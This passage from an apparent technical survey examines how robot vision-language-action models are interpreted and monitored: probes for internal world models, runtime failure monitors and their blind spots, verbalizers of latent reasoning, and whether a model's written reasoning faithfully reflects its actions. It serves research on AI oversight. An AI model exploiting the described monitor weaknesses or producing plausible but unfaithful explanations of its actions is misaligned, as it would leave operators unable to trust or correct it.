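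In an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, the activations did not consistently predict the change better than the embeddings, and sometimes did worse. Molinari and colleagues take this as a hint that the ability emerges with more training. The activations' advantage was smaller in versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO than in the original model.

### The argument for an internal world model

In reinforcement learning, a world model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A system that has one can compare the consequences of several actions before choosing. OpenVLA learned to imitate operators, and nothing in its training rewarded it for predicting consequences. Molinari and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it has developed a world model, by an argument with four premises:

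1. The mark of a world model is a state transition function.
2. Differences between OpenVLA's image embeddings represent changes in the state of the world.
3. Probes can predict these differences from OpenVLA's activations.
4. Probes predict them less well from the embeddings alone, so OpenVLA's layers, and not the probe, must supply the extra information.

The second premise is reasonable, since embeddings become steadily less similar as the time between frames grows. Good evidence also supports the third premise. Molinari and colleagues shuffled the labels 100 times for each of the 123 probes with a positive $R^2$, and no probe could predict the shuffled labels.

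The fourth premise shows that the layers add something useful, but the added information could be the coming action. OpenVLA exists to compute actions, so its activations should contain the one it is about to take. Call this action $u_t$ and suppose that a linear map recovers it from the activations $h_t$, so that $u_t \approx A h_t$. Suppose also that the image changes roughly in proportion to the action, so that $\Delta e \approx B u_t$. Then

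$$\Delta e \approx B A\, h_t,$$

and a linear probe can predict the change by learning the product $BA$. OpenVLA has to provide only $A$. The probe can learn $B$, the effect of the action on the image, from the recordings. A model with no information about consequences would pass the test.

The embedding baseline can't rule out this explanation, because an embedding of the image contains neither the instruction nor the model's decision. A better baseline would give the probe both the embedding and the robot's action. If the activations still improved the prediction, they would contain information about consequences beyond the action itself. Molinari and colleagues did not run this comparison.

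They also prove that a linear map can recover future states from the activations of a fixed policy. The proof assumes that the activations form part of a complete set of functions of the present state. It also treats the robot and its policy as a single system, $e_{t+1} = F(e_t)$, in which the present determines the future because the policy sets the action. Any sufficiently rich set of functions of the present would then predict the future, whether or not the network represents how the world responds to actions.

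The evidence for the rival explanation isn't conclusive either. Fine-tuning on LIBERO should make the activations more predictive of the next action in LIBERO, but it reduced their advantage over the embeddings. Molinari and colleagues also describe averaging over image patches, which come before the instruction and so can't encode a decision based on it.

The difference would matter for the use Molinari and colleagues propose, in which a person could inspect the predicted change before the robot moves and veto the action. If someone had glued the bowl to the table, a probe that had only learned what usually follows a lifting action would still predict a lifted bowl.

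### Outcomes of a given action sequence

Jeong and colleagues make the action an explicit input to the probe. Let $x$ be the physical state, $u$ a sequence of actions and $F_u(x)$ the state after the robot carries out $u$. They aim to predict $\psi(F_u(x))$, where $\psi$ is a quantity such as the height of a mug.

An ordinary probe outputs one number for each activation. If the gripper is holding the mug, however, one action sequence will raise it and another will lower it, and the activation at the start is the same in both cases. No fixed direction can give both answers. Jeong and colleagues therefore let the probe's weights depend on the actions:

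$$\psi(F_u(x)) = h(x) \cdot w_\psi(u).$$

They illustrate this with a simple vehicle that has a sideways position $p$, a heading $\theta$, a forward speed $v$ and a turning rate $\omega$. Its sideways speed is $\theta v$. After one second its sideways position is

$$p + \theta \int_0^1 v(t)\,dt + \iint_{t_1<t_2} \omega(t_1)\,v(t_2)\,dt_1\,dt_2.$$

This is the product of a vector that depends only on the state, $(p, \theta, 1)$, and a vector that depends only on the actions, made up of 1 and the two integrals. The double integral depends on the order of the actions. If the vehicle starts with $p$ and $\theta$ at zero, turns at rate 1 for half a second, and then drives at speed 1 for half a second, the double integral is 0.25 and the vehicle ends up 0.25 to the side. If it drives first and then turns, the integral is zero and it ends up straight ahead. Mathematicians call the full collection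 of such nested integrals the signature of the action sequence.

Jeong and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of systems, a vector of finite length can support probes of this form for several quantities at once, to any desired accuracy. They assume that the controls enter the equations of motion linearly and stay within bounds, that the horizon is short enough for a series expansion to converge, and that the dynamics are analytic (a strong form of smoothness). Contact conflicts with the last assumption because a mug's motion changes abruptly when the fingers touch it. The theorem also shows only that a suitable vector exists, so experiments are needed to find out whether a trained VLA has one.

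For this, they used OpenVLA-OFT and the task with the two mugs and two plates. From each of 404 saved simulator states, they ran 32 sequences of eight actions: the model's own sequence and 31 smooth variations of it. They then trained three linear probes on the last layer to predict how far each mug moved. The first used only the activations. The second added a term for the actions, which gives a sequence the same effect in every state. The third, a bilinear probe, multiplied the activations by the action sequence's signature, so the effect of a sequence could depend on the state. The bilinear probe had the highest $R^2$ on held-out episodes for every coordinate.

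| Movement of | Ignoring actions | Adding actions | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| White mug, x | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| White mug, y | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| White mug, height | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, x | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, y | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The bilinear probe's advantage makes physical sense, since an upward movement raises a mug only if the gripper is holding it. The bilinear probe was no better than the additive one for the hand itself, which moves as commanded in any state. Neural networks improved the predictions for the mugs by at most about 0.03.

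The bilinear term improves predictions of height the most. When the probe assumed the mugs wouldn't move, it predicted their future heights with an $R^2$ of 0.64 and 0.62. With the bilinear term, the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.96. The yellow-and-white mug's future x position remained hard to predict, with an $R^2$ of 0.59, mainly because the probe couldn't locate the mug accurately to begin with.

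The probe scored between 0.66 and 0.91 without any input indicating which of the 32 action sequences the robot would carry out, which supports the rival explanation of Molinari and colleagues' results. Jeong and colleagues explain that OpenVLA-OFT computes its actions directly from the activations the probe reads, so a linear probe already captures the effect of the model's own sequence, and most of the variations are close to that sequence.

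They conclude that the activations encode what an action will do to the objects. A more cautious reading is that the activations encode the facts the effect depends on, such as whether the gripper is holding the mug, and the probe learns the effect from thousands of simulated outcomes. All the comparison probes use the same activations, so the experiment doesn't show how well a bilinear probe would do with the image embeddings. It controls for the action but not the input, while Molinari and colleagues do the opposite. The directions that predict an outcome are also poor for steering unless one accounts for the model's action head.

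### Learning to recognise failed attempts

A runtime monitor watches a robot during a task and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, built one for OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST that uses only the last layer's activations. They recorded successful and failed rollouts and trained a small network $g$ on them. Each step adds a number between 0 and 1 to the failure score:

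$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(h_\tau)).$$

Another version uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a running memory of earlier steps. Both versions need only one label per rollout, so training treats every frame of a failed attempt as a failure, even the frames before anything went wrong. This may teach the network to spot early signs of failure, but it may also teach it to recognise layouts in which the robot tends to fail.

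A detector can take an even simpler shortcut by using elapsed time. LIBERO's simulator stops when the robot succeeds, while a failed rollout runs to the time limit, so counting steps would be enough to separate the two perfectly. Gu and colleagues removed this advantage by scoring all rollouts of a task at the length of the shortest one.

Gu and colleagues measured failure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the simulated benchmarks, the feedforward version of their detector scored 0.81 on tasks seen in training and 0.78 on unseen tasks, where the best alternative scored 0.74. On a physical robot arm running π0-FAST, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, no method exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks. They suggest that these failures were more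 varied than those in simulation.

To turn the score into an alarm, they used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold $c_t$ for each time step from the scores of successful rollouts. If a new successful rollout comes from the same distribution, then

$$P(s_t \le c_t \text{ for all } t) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

so at most a share $\alpha$ of successes should trigger a false alarm. The guarantee needn't hold for a new task, whose scores may have a different distribution. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm rate was close to $\alpha$ on two of the five benchmarks and higher on the other three.

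### Task progress in π0.5

Collecting failures is laborious, and a robot can fail in ways that the training data don't include. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for π0.5 on successful demonstrations alone. A linear probe takes the backbone's activations, averaged over all tokens, and predicts the fraction of the demonstration that remains, $\zeta_t = 1 - t/T$, where $T$ is the demonstration's length. This label needs no human annotation. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't state which layer they used, and they didn't probe the action expert.

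The alarm depends on how far the robot is behind schedule. With $\mu$ for the average length of a successful demonstration, the score is

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right).$$

Suppose a task usually takes 100 steps. After 60 steps, 40 percent of it should remain. If the probe's estimate is 75 percent, perhaps because the robot has missed the cup twice, the score is the difference, 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set from successful demonstrations.

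In simulation, they trained the probe on 300 demonstrations of six tasks and tested it on 600 rollouts, half of them failures. They also trained both versions of SAFE on the same model's activations, adding 300 failed rollouts to the training data. To test generalisation, they trained on three tasks and tested on the other three, in all 20 combinations. People marked the start of each failure by hand, and the frame-level scores measure how well a monitor separates the frames after that point from all others.

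| Measure | Progress probe | SAFE, feedforward | SAFE, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for rollouts, all tasks | 0.909 | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| AUROC for rollouts, unseen tasks | 0.900 | 0.896 | 0.859 |
| AUROC for frames, all tasks | 0.788 | 0.894 | 0.851 |
| AUROC for frames, unseen tasks | 0.794 | 0.866 | 0.803 |
| Failures caught by mid-episode | 19% | 8% | 37% |
| Failures caught by the end | 64% | 77% | 72% |
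| Average time of alarm, as share of episode | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The shares of failures caught are measured at a threshold where 5 percent of successful rollouts trigger an alarm. The progress probe ranks whole rollouts about as well as SAFE does and needs no failures for training. SAFE is better at identifying the frames in which the robot has already failed. This may be partly because its feedforward score can only rise during a rollout, and every frame after a failure is labeled a failure.

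When failures are rare, even a 5 percent false-alarm rate could make most alarms false. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and fails at 50 of them. The progress probe would catch about 32 failures and raise about 48 false alarms, so three alarms in five would be false. Many of the correct alarms would also come late. No monitor in the table caught more than 11 percent of failures in the first quarter of an episode. Bhardwaj and colleagues report alarm times as a fraction of the whole episode, not relative to the start of the failure, so an alarm 60 percent of the way through might come before or after the robot drops a cup.

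The progress score includes elapsed time, so it could benefit from the shortcut that Gu and colleagues removed. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report cutting the rollouts to equal length. But elapsed time probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the same procedure reached an AUROC of only 0.61 when they applied it to activations from Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates progress from robot videos.

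In the same test, activations from PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built, scored 0.88, and those from π0.5 scored 0.93. On successful rollouts, the probe's $R^2$ for progress was 0.69 with PaliGemma and 0.83 with π0.5. Robot training thus improved the signal, but most of it was already present in a model never trained on robot actions. A monitor may depend mainly on information about how far the task has progressed, and less on the model's plans. The main advantage of using π0.5's own activations may be speed, since the probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per estimate and Robometer takes 550.

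On a physical arm, with 20 rollouts for each of six tasks, the probe's frame-level AUROC was 0.78 overall, compared with 0.73 for the feedforward version of SAFE. On unseen tasks, the probe scored 0.81 and SAFE scored 0.60. Scores on single tasks are less stable. On pouring coffee beans into a bowl, the probe scored 0.26 after training on all six tasks, much worse than guessing, and 0.84 after training without that task, though neither number is reliable with so few rollouts.

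### Unfamiliar scenes and failing actions

A failure monitor's alarm can respond to unfamiliar input or to a failing action. A monitor that detects unfamiliar input will stop a robot that is working successfully on a tablecloth absent from its training data. The same monitor won't raise an alarm when the robot closes its gripper just beside a familiar bowl in a familiar kitchen. Tests in which most failures look unfamiliar and most successes look familiar can't distinguish this monitor from one that detects failing actions.

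Unseen tasks partly test whether the progress probe responds only to novelty, because successes on those tasks also look unfamiliar. Bhardwaj and colleagues included several novelty detectors, which learn from successful rollouts and flag anything different. In simulation, a novelty detector using π0.5's activations had an AUROC of 0.904 when its training covered all the tasks and 0.634 when it didn't. Two detectors using camera images fell from about 0.88 to about 0.66. The progress probe hardly changed, so it probably responds to more than novelty. On the physical arm, however, the novelty detector using activations scored 0.69 in both conditions.

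SAFE learns from failures as well as successes, which should make it less reliant on novelty as a sign of failure. Gu and colleagues designed it this way because a general-purpose robot will often meet new tasks that it can do. The extra false alarms on unseen tasks suggest that SAFE still relies on novelty to some extent. Some of its success in simulation may also come from failures that are easy to detect. When π0-FAST failed in LIBERO, its activations clustered in one region, whatever the task. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a common type of failure in which the arm moves into strange positions and leaves the camera's view. On the physical robot, where failures were more diverse, a similar plot showed no clear separation between successes and failures.

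Failures that look normal are harder to detect. In the coffee-bean task, the robot can make the same movements as in its demonstrations and still spill some beans, which occupy only a small part of the image. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the activations then change too little to reveal the failure. A robot that carries the wrong cup to the right place might also appear to be making normal progress. Neither Bhardwaj's group nor Gu's reports separately how often its monitors detect such failures.

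## Translating internal states into words

A probe or a failure monitor gives a number for a quantity that a researcher chose in advance. If nobody trained a probe to predict which cup the robot is about to carry, researchers can miss that it has chosen the wrong one. A description in words could cover facts that nobody thought to label, but readers may believe a fluent description even when it doesn't match the vector it describes.

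"Decoding into language" can refer to three procedures. Vocabulary projection lists the tokens in the model's own vocabulary that score highest for a given internal vector. A verbalizer is a second network trained to turn vectors into sentences. Written reasoning is text that the VLA generates alongside its actions, such as π0.5's subtasks. All three could produce the words "pick up the red cup", but what the words are evidence of would depend on the procedure.

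### Splitting a layer into value vectors

Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward block as well as attention. The block processes each token separately. From the token's vector $x$ it computes $m$ coefficients, $f_1(x), \dots, f_m(x)$, and uses them to weight the $m$ rows of a matrix, $w_1, \dots, w_m$:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, w_i.$$

The rows $w_i$ are the block's value vectors. They are fixed weights, so the scene affects only their coefficients.

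A value vector has as many numbers as the residual stream, to which the block adds its output. To choose a token, a language model multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix $U$ with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score. If one ignores normalisation and the layers in between, the block changes the scores like this:

$$U\big(x + \mathrm{FFN}(x)\big) = Ux + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, U w_i.$$

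Each entry of $U w_i$ is the amount that value vector $i$ adds to one token's score per unit of the vector's coefficient. Softmax turns these entries into probabilities, and the most probable tokens serve as the vector's label.

In an invented example with a vocabulary of three tokens, $U w_i$ is 4 for "low", 1 for "high" and 0 for "mouse". The probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the vector's label is "low". In a scene where its coefficient is 0.5, the vector raises the score of "low" by 2. Coefficients can also be negative in these models, and at −0.5 the same vector lowers the score by 2. A reader therefore can't tell from the label alone whether the layer is promoting "low" or suppressing it. Labels are also less reliable in early layers, because many later layers can transform the vector before it reaches $U$.

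### Value vectors before and after robot training

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this projection to study how robot training changes a vision-language model. They compared π0 with PaliGemma, its original backbone. They randomly sampled 10 value vectors from each of the 18 layers in each model and examined each vector's top 30 tokens. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least 4 of the 30 tokens followed a common pattern. They called the pattern non-semantic if a shallow rule explained it, such as words starting with the same three letters, and semantic otherwise.

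The tokens for one PaliGemma vector in layer 14 included "mouse", "keyboard" and "clavier", the French word for keyboard. In π0, the tokens for a vector in layer 15 included "tough", "strength" and "strongest", and those for one in layer 18 included Spanish given names. Other vectors had no identifiable pattern. Meaningful vectors were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, and many of the patterns were semantic, although π0's robot training optimized only for correct actions.

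Häon and colleagues call one model in this comparison π0, but it is probably π0-FAST, because their examples include action tokens, which π0-FAST outputs and the flow-matching π0 does not. If so, the result concerns a model that generates actions without a separate action expert. They left OpenVLA out of this test because its smaller vocabulary makes single tokens harder to interpret.

The sample is small, with 10 vectors from each of 18 layers, or 180 per model, while the paper's numbering of value vectors runs past 275,000. If half of a model's vectors were meaningful, an estimate from 180 vectors would fall within about 7 percentage points of the true share 95 percent of the time, and the estimated difference between two models would fall within about 10. For a single layer, with 10 vectors, the margin is about 31 points. The data can therefore rule out a collapse in the share of meaningful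 vectors during robot training, but not a moderate loss, and they are too few to give a precise estimate for any one layer.

The criterion is also lenient. Related words tend to have similar rows in $U$, so even a random vector might have "low", "Low" and "LOW" among its top tokens. This affects both models equally, so it doesn't undermine the comparison. But the share of meaningful vectors is hard to interpret without a count for random vectors, which Häon and colleagues don't report.

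A pattern can also survive robot training without the robot using it, because training changes a weight only to the extent that the change reduces the error. A value vector for Spanish names, for example, could keep its pattern because it hardly affects any action. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that the projections don't prove a causal link, and they test for one by raising the coefficients of vectors with labels such as "slow" and "low" and measuring how the robot moves.

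Häon and colleagues also counted how many of each vector's top 100 tokens were action tokens in both OpenVLA and π0. The share was highest in the last layer but was at least a few percent in every layer. OpenVLA's 256 action tokens make up only 0.8 percent of Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary, so a few percent is more than picking tokens at random would give. Häon and colleagues infer that VLAs refine their actions from the earliest layers on, rather than switching at some depth from processing the task to processing control. Counting the same tokens in the models before robot training would be a better baseline than random picking, since OpenVLA's action tokens were originally rare words with patterns of their own.

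The researchers compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID to see what further training on one dataset changes. For each token, they tested whether how often it appeared in the value vectors' top 100 lists had changed by more than chance would explain. Nearly all of the most significant changes involved action tokens. The original model's value vectors were spread fairly evenly over the action tokens, while the fine-tuned model's were concentrated on some of them. The 200 most common tokens in DROID's instructions became 1.2 times as frequent on average. Their mean z-score was 1.0, too low to be convincing for any single token, although most of the 200 shifted in the same direction. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have mainly changed which movements the model can easily produce, with only a slight effect on which words its value vectors promote.

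Value-vector labels describe the model's parts. They don't show an operator what the handoff contains at a given moment, since that depends on thousands of coefficients at hundreds of tokens. One could instead multiply an activation by $U$ directly, but in a model with a separate action expert, the activations that matter lead to a movement, not a token. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a counterpart for such models. It passes the hidden states of the action tokens after each layer through the model's own action output layer, without training a probe. The result is the direction in which the unfinished computation would shift the action chunk, which can be compared between two instructions at the same recorded moment of a rollout. A person still has to put each layer's motion into words.

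### Fast-ThinkAct's verbalizer

Some VLAs write out a plan before they act, which slows them down. ThinkAct, a 3-billion-parameter model of this kind, takes 5.7 seconds per decision. Huang, Man and colleagues (2026) cut this to 0.8 seconds in *Fast-ThinkAct* by replacing the written plan, typically about 250 tokens, with six vectors. They then trained a verbalizer to turn these vectors, or latents, back into text.

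Training starts with two copies of the same vision-language model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes five reasoning texts for each example and receives a reward for each text, based partly on whether it plans the gripper's path correctly. Reinforcement learning makes texts with above-average rewards more likely. Huang and colleagues keep the best text, $\tau^+$, and the worst, $\tau^-$, from each group of five.

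The student writes no text. It generates six latents, $z$, one after another. The verbalizer, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads them through added attention layers. For the first 3,000 training steps it learns to reproduce the teacher's best text from the latents. Huang and colleagues then freeze it and train the student for another 1,500 steps on a loss that compares the two texts:

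$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verb}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(\tau^+\mid z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{p(\tau^-\mid z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right]\right), \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the verbalizer assigns to the text without seeing the latents. Dividing by it means the student gets no credit for text the verbalizer would have produced anyway. The loss is 0.31 if the latents raise the log-probability of the good text by 10 and leave that of the bad text unchanged, and 0.69 if they raise both equally.

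The student also has to plan a path. Five spatial tokens follow the latents, and a small network converts the student's output at each one into a waypoint, a position in the camera image that the gripper should pass through. Another loss pulls the student's hidden state at the start of its answer towards the teacher's. Finally, Huang and colleagues freeze the student and train an action model, which serves as the action expert, to produce movements.

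The verbalizer reads the six latents, while the action model reads the keys and values of the five spatial tokens, taken from the student's early layers. The spatial tokens come after the latents, so attention can carry information from the latents to the action model. But the spatial tokens can also attend directly to the image and the instruction. For example, the latents might encode "pick up the red cup" while the spatial tokens get the cup's location from the image. The verbalizer's sentence would then describe vectors that had little effect on the movement.

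Even the waypoints don't show exactly what the action model receives. The small network computes them from the spatial tokens' final outputs, while the action model receives the early-layer keys and values. Huang and colleagues tried giving the action model the final outputs instead, which would have let a person see on the camera image a path computed from the same vectors the action model received. Success on LIBERO was 87.1 percent with the final outputs, compared with 89.7 percent with the early keys and values.

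Training the student without the verbalizer loss lowered the success rate from 89.7 to 88.6 percent on LIBERO, from 68.7 to 67.3 percent on the simulated benchmark SimplerEnv, and from 46.1 to 44.9 percent on RoboTwin2.0, which tests two-armed robots. The consistent drop suggests that learning to produce latents that can be described in words helps the student a little. But the loss also changes the student's weights, which could improve the spatial tokens, so the drop doesn't show that the action model uses what the sentences describe.

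The loss compares the verbalizer's text only with the teacher's text, not with the robot's movement. Huang and colleagues print two comparisons of teacher text and verbalized text, both from question-answering benchmarks. One question is whether a room is on the ground floor. The teacher's long text wrongly says that it is, while the shorter verbalized text cites the view from the window and gives the correct answer. This is good evidence that the latents support sensible answers about images, but monitoring robots requires evidence about movements.

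Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer, like other language models, sometimes produces "plausible but inaccurate descriptions". They add that these errors don't affect the robot's actions, because the verbalizer is used only for interpretation. But this also means that an operator who relies on the text can read a false description while the robot moves normally, and nothing in the system will correct the error.

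### Latents closer to the action

Other designs give the action expert the reasoning vectors directly. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (Bai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that writes its reasoning and gradually replaces the words with learned vectors until no text remains. These vectors then condition an action expert. A verbalizer trained on them would translate part of what the action expert receives, unlike Fast-ThinkAct's verbalizer.

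Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, replace written reasoning with "continuous thoughts" that their model never decodes into text. They argue that text suits tasks better than movements, because a step such as "open the drawer" stays the same over many action chunks. They test the thoughts by checking whether a second copy of the model can use them to predict the right action. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first's, so the two encode information in much the same way. The second copy's success shows that the thoughts carry useful information, but it does not help a person read them.

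In language-model research, some decoders take activations from an already trained model and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. It is unclear whether anyone has trained such a decoder on the handoff of an ordinary VLA, whose vectors were not trained to match language. The closest work is *Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026), which trains the action expert to form vectors that match a language model's description of the movement.

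For each stretch of a demonstration, Lee and colleagues give a frozen vision-language model the current image, the instruction, a rough summary of the actions and a video of what the robot did next. The model writes a sentence about the purpose of the movement. They save its middle-layer vectors from before the sentence as the "intent" and its final-layer vectors for the sentence as the "textual purpose". They then add learned queries to the action expert and train them to recover the intent from the robot's normal inputs, without the video. The following layers jointly predict the actions, the textual purpose and the appearance of the final scene.

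With this training, GR00T N1.7's success rate on four simulated tasks rose from 64.3 to 84.7 percent, though one task accounted for about three quarters of the gain. The intent vectors sit inside the action expert, where they can influence the movement, and they resemble vectors that a language model turned into a sentence. They capture only the kind of purpose that the teacher model identifies in a video. If something else inside the action expert made it grip a cup in an unusual way, the intent vector could still match "lift the cup".

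### Text written beside an action

Even when a VLA writes out its reasoning, its internal states may still need translating, because the text is an output and its relation to the movement is an open question. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap" for a mismatch between the written plan and the outcome of the robot's actions. For example, a robot may write "pick up the red cup" and then pick up the blue one. A different failure, which is harder to see, is that the robot picks up the red cup for reasons unrelated to what it wrote.

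In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) built a model in which the text generated at each step cannot influence the movement at that step. The backbone learns to generate text about the scene and the plan, and a flow-matching action expert produces the movement. A mask prevents the action expert from attending to the current step's text. The text also cannot affect the action expert indirectly through the backbone's representations of the image and instruction, because these come before the text and cannot attend to it.

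The table compares TacitVLA with two other policies. Explicit Reasoning has the same training data and loss as TacitVLA, but its action expert can attend to the text. No Reasoning has the same architecture but never learns to write text. Results are success rates in percent, except on the driving benchmark PhysicalAI-AV, where they are scores for whole scenes.

| Benchmark | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA |
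|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| PhysicalAI-AV | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| RoboMME, counting tasks | 79.0 | 86.7 | 89.5 |
| RMBench, four tasks | 60.4 | 77.0 | 77.5 |

LIBERO-Plus, which changes LIBERO's scenes in seven ways, is the most informative benchmark for robot arms here, because nearly every policy now succeeds on LIBERO itself. Learning to generate text improved success on LIBERO-Plus by more than five points, but using the text while acting added at most 0.6 points. Lu, You and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes through training. Learning to predict the text improves the backbone's vectors for the image and the instruction, which the action expert uses. At run time, Explicit Reasoning generates its text from inputs the action expert already has, so the text adds no new information, and generating it increases the time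 per action on LIBERO from 147 to 495 milliseconds.

TacitVLA can skip the text on the first three benchmarks or write it while the arm is already moving. The text could still describe the movement accurately, since both depend on the same backbone. But if an operator changed "red cup" to "blue cup" in the text, the arm would still go to the red cup.

In RoboMME and RMBench, which test memory, the text cannot affect the current movement but does affect later ones. After each step, the model adds the subtask it has written to a list, which the action expert can attend to from the next step on. In RMBench's Press Button task, the robot has to press a button a set number of times, and only the list records how many presses it has made. TacitVLA had a success rate of 74.3 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for No Reasoning, which keeps no list.

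The comparison shows that a VLA can work without using its own text, but some VLAs do use theirs. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes its reasoning in plain text and then decodes actions from it. On LIBERO's Goal subset, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, giving the model an instruction that named the wrong object lowered its success rate. Keeping the wrong instruction but replacing the reasoning text with what the model writes when the instruction is correct recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success, while wrong reasoning text made the robot act incorrectly.

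In tests with corrupted reasoning, however, DeepThinkVLA's actions were sensitive to the objects named in its text, but not to spatial terms, the order of the steps or whether the wording was coherent (*When Reasoning Helps Action*, 2026). If the text is "take the bowl on the left", an operator could rely on "bowl" but not on "left".

A driving model's written reasoning can also get better or worse independently of its driving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model arrives at its action. They compared Alpamayo, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often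 brought the planned path closer to a human driver's even where the text hadn't changed in substance or had become worse. Better driving therefore doesn't show that the explanations have become more accurate, though the planned path may still depend on the text.

### Editing a vector to test its translation

A model's words and movements can agree because both depend on the same image. Foutter and colleagues show formally why this agreement doesn't prove that the words guide the movements. They check five links in a driving model's text, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the stated decision. A faithful model passes every check, but so can a model that computes its path without using the text. Testing what they call mechanistic faithfulness requires changing the text and observing the result. If "keep lane" is changed to "turn right", the car must turn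 right, and information from the image must not be able to restore the original path.

A translation of vectors needs the same kind of test. Let $h$ be the vectors that the translator reads, $T(h)$ the words it produces, and $a(h, s)$ the robot's action chunk, where $s$ stands for everything else the action depends on, including the noise. The researcher takes a run in which the robot reaches for the red cup and replaces $h$ with $h'$ from a run in which it reaches for the blue cup. The translation passes if $T(h')$ mentions the blue cup and $a(h', s)$ moves the hand towards it. If only the words change, the action expert doesn't take its target from these vectors. If the hand changes direction but the words stay the same, the translation leaves out information that affects the movement.

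The researcher must edit only the vectors that the translator takes as input. Replacing the whole handoff would send the arm to the blue cup and change the words, even if the target and the words depended on entirely different vectors. The researcher should also make edits of the same size that do not affect the choice of cup, after which neither the words nor the target should change. The translator must not receive the image or the instruction, because it could then name the cup without using $h$.

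In Fast-ThinkAct, a researcher could replace the six latents, let the student recompute the spatial tokens, and compare the verbalizer's text with the arm's path, but Huang and colleagues report no such experiment. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* tests how text affects movement, but it edits the text rather than a vector. Häon and colleagues edit the coefficients of value vectors and measure the movement, but their labels come from fixed weights, so the edit can't change them. None of these studies runs the full test on a VLA's handoff.

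Lee and colleagues come closest, by making a version of the test part of training. In some training steps they replace the intent vectors with those of another example and measure how much worse the later layers predict the actions, the textual purpose and the final scene. With $D_{\text{right}}$ for the error with the right intent, $D_{\text{swap}}$ for the error with the wrong one and $m$ for a margin, the penalty is

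$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}} = \max(0,\; m + D_{\text{right}} - D_{\text{swap}}).$$

The penalty disappears once the wrong intent makes the predictions sufficiently worse. The predictions don't have to become right for the other example, so an arm that jerked to a halt would also avoid the penalty. Because $D$ combines the errors for actions, text and scene, a large change in one could make up for no change in another. Lee and colleagues conclude from separate interventions on whole rollouts that the action expert does use the intent. In the training steps with the swap, however, information from the backbone can reach the actions only through the intent vectors, whereas on a working robot the action tokens can also attend to the backbone directly.

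## Finding features without choosing them in advance

A probe can find only a quantity that a researcher chose in advance. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on unlabeled activations. This produces a dictionary of thousands of directions, called features, and researchers then try to find out what each one means.

### Why one number mixes several quantities

If a layer with 1,024 numbers per token reserved each number for one quantity, it could represent only 1,024 quantities. A model that handles many objects and tasks probably needs more, but few of them matter at once. For example, the angle of a drawer handle is irrelevant while the robot reaches for a bowl. Training can therefore fit more quantities into a layer than the layer has numbers by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition.

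Take an invented layer with two numbers and three quantities, each with its own direction:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

Let $d_1$ stand for "the gripper is closing", $d_2$ for "the hand is above the bowl" and $d_3$ for "the drawer is open". At strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73) if only $d_2$ is present and (−1, −1.73) if only $d_3$ is present. The first number is −1 in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone whether the hand is above the bowl or the drawer is open.

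### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a coefficient for every feature, and the decoder adds up the features' directions, weighted by their coefficients, to rebuild the activation $h$:

$$c_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat{h} = b_0 + \sum_{i} c_i\, d_i.$$

If the encoder in the example uses the same directions as the decoder ($e_i = d_i$) and every $b$ is zero, the three products $e_i \cdot h$ for the activation (−1, 1.73) are −1, 2 and −1. The encoder replaces the negative products with zeros, which leaves the coefficients (0, 2, 0). The only non-zero coefficient is the one for "the hand is above the bowl", and the decoder returns exactly the original activation.

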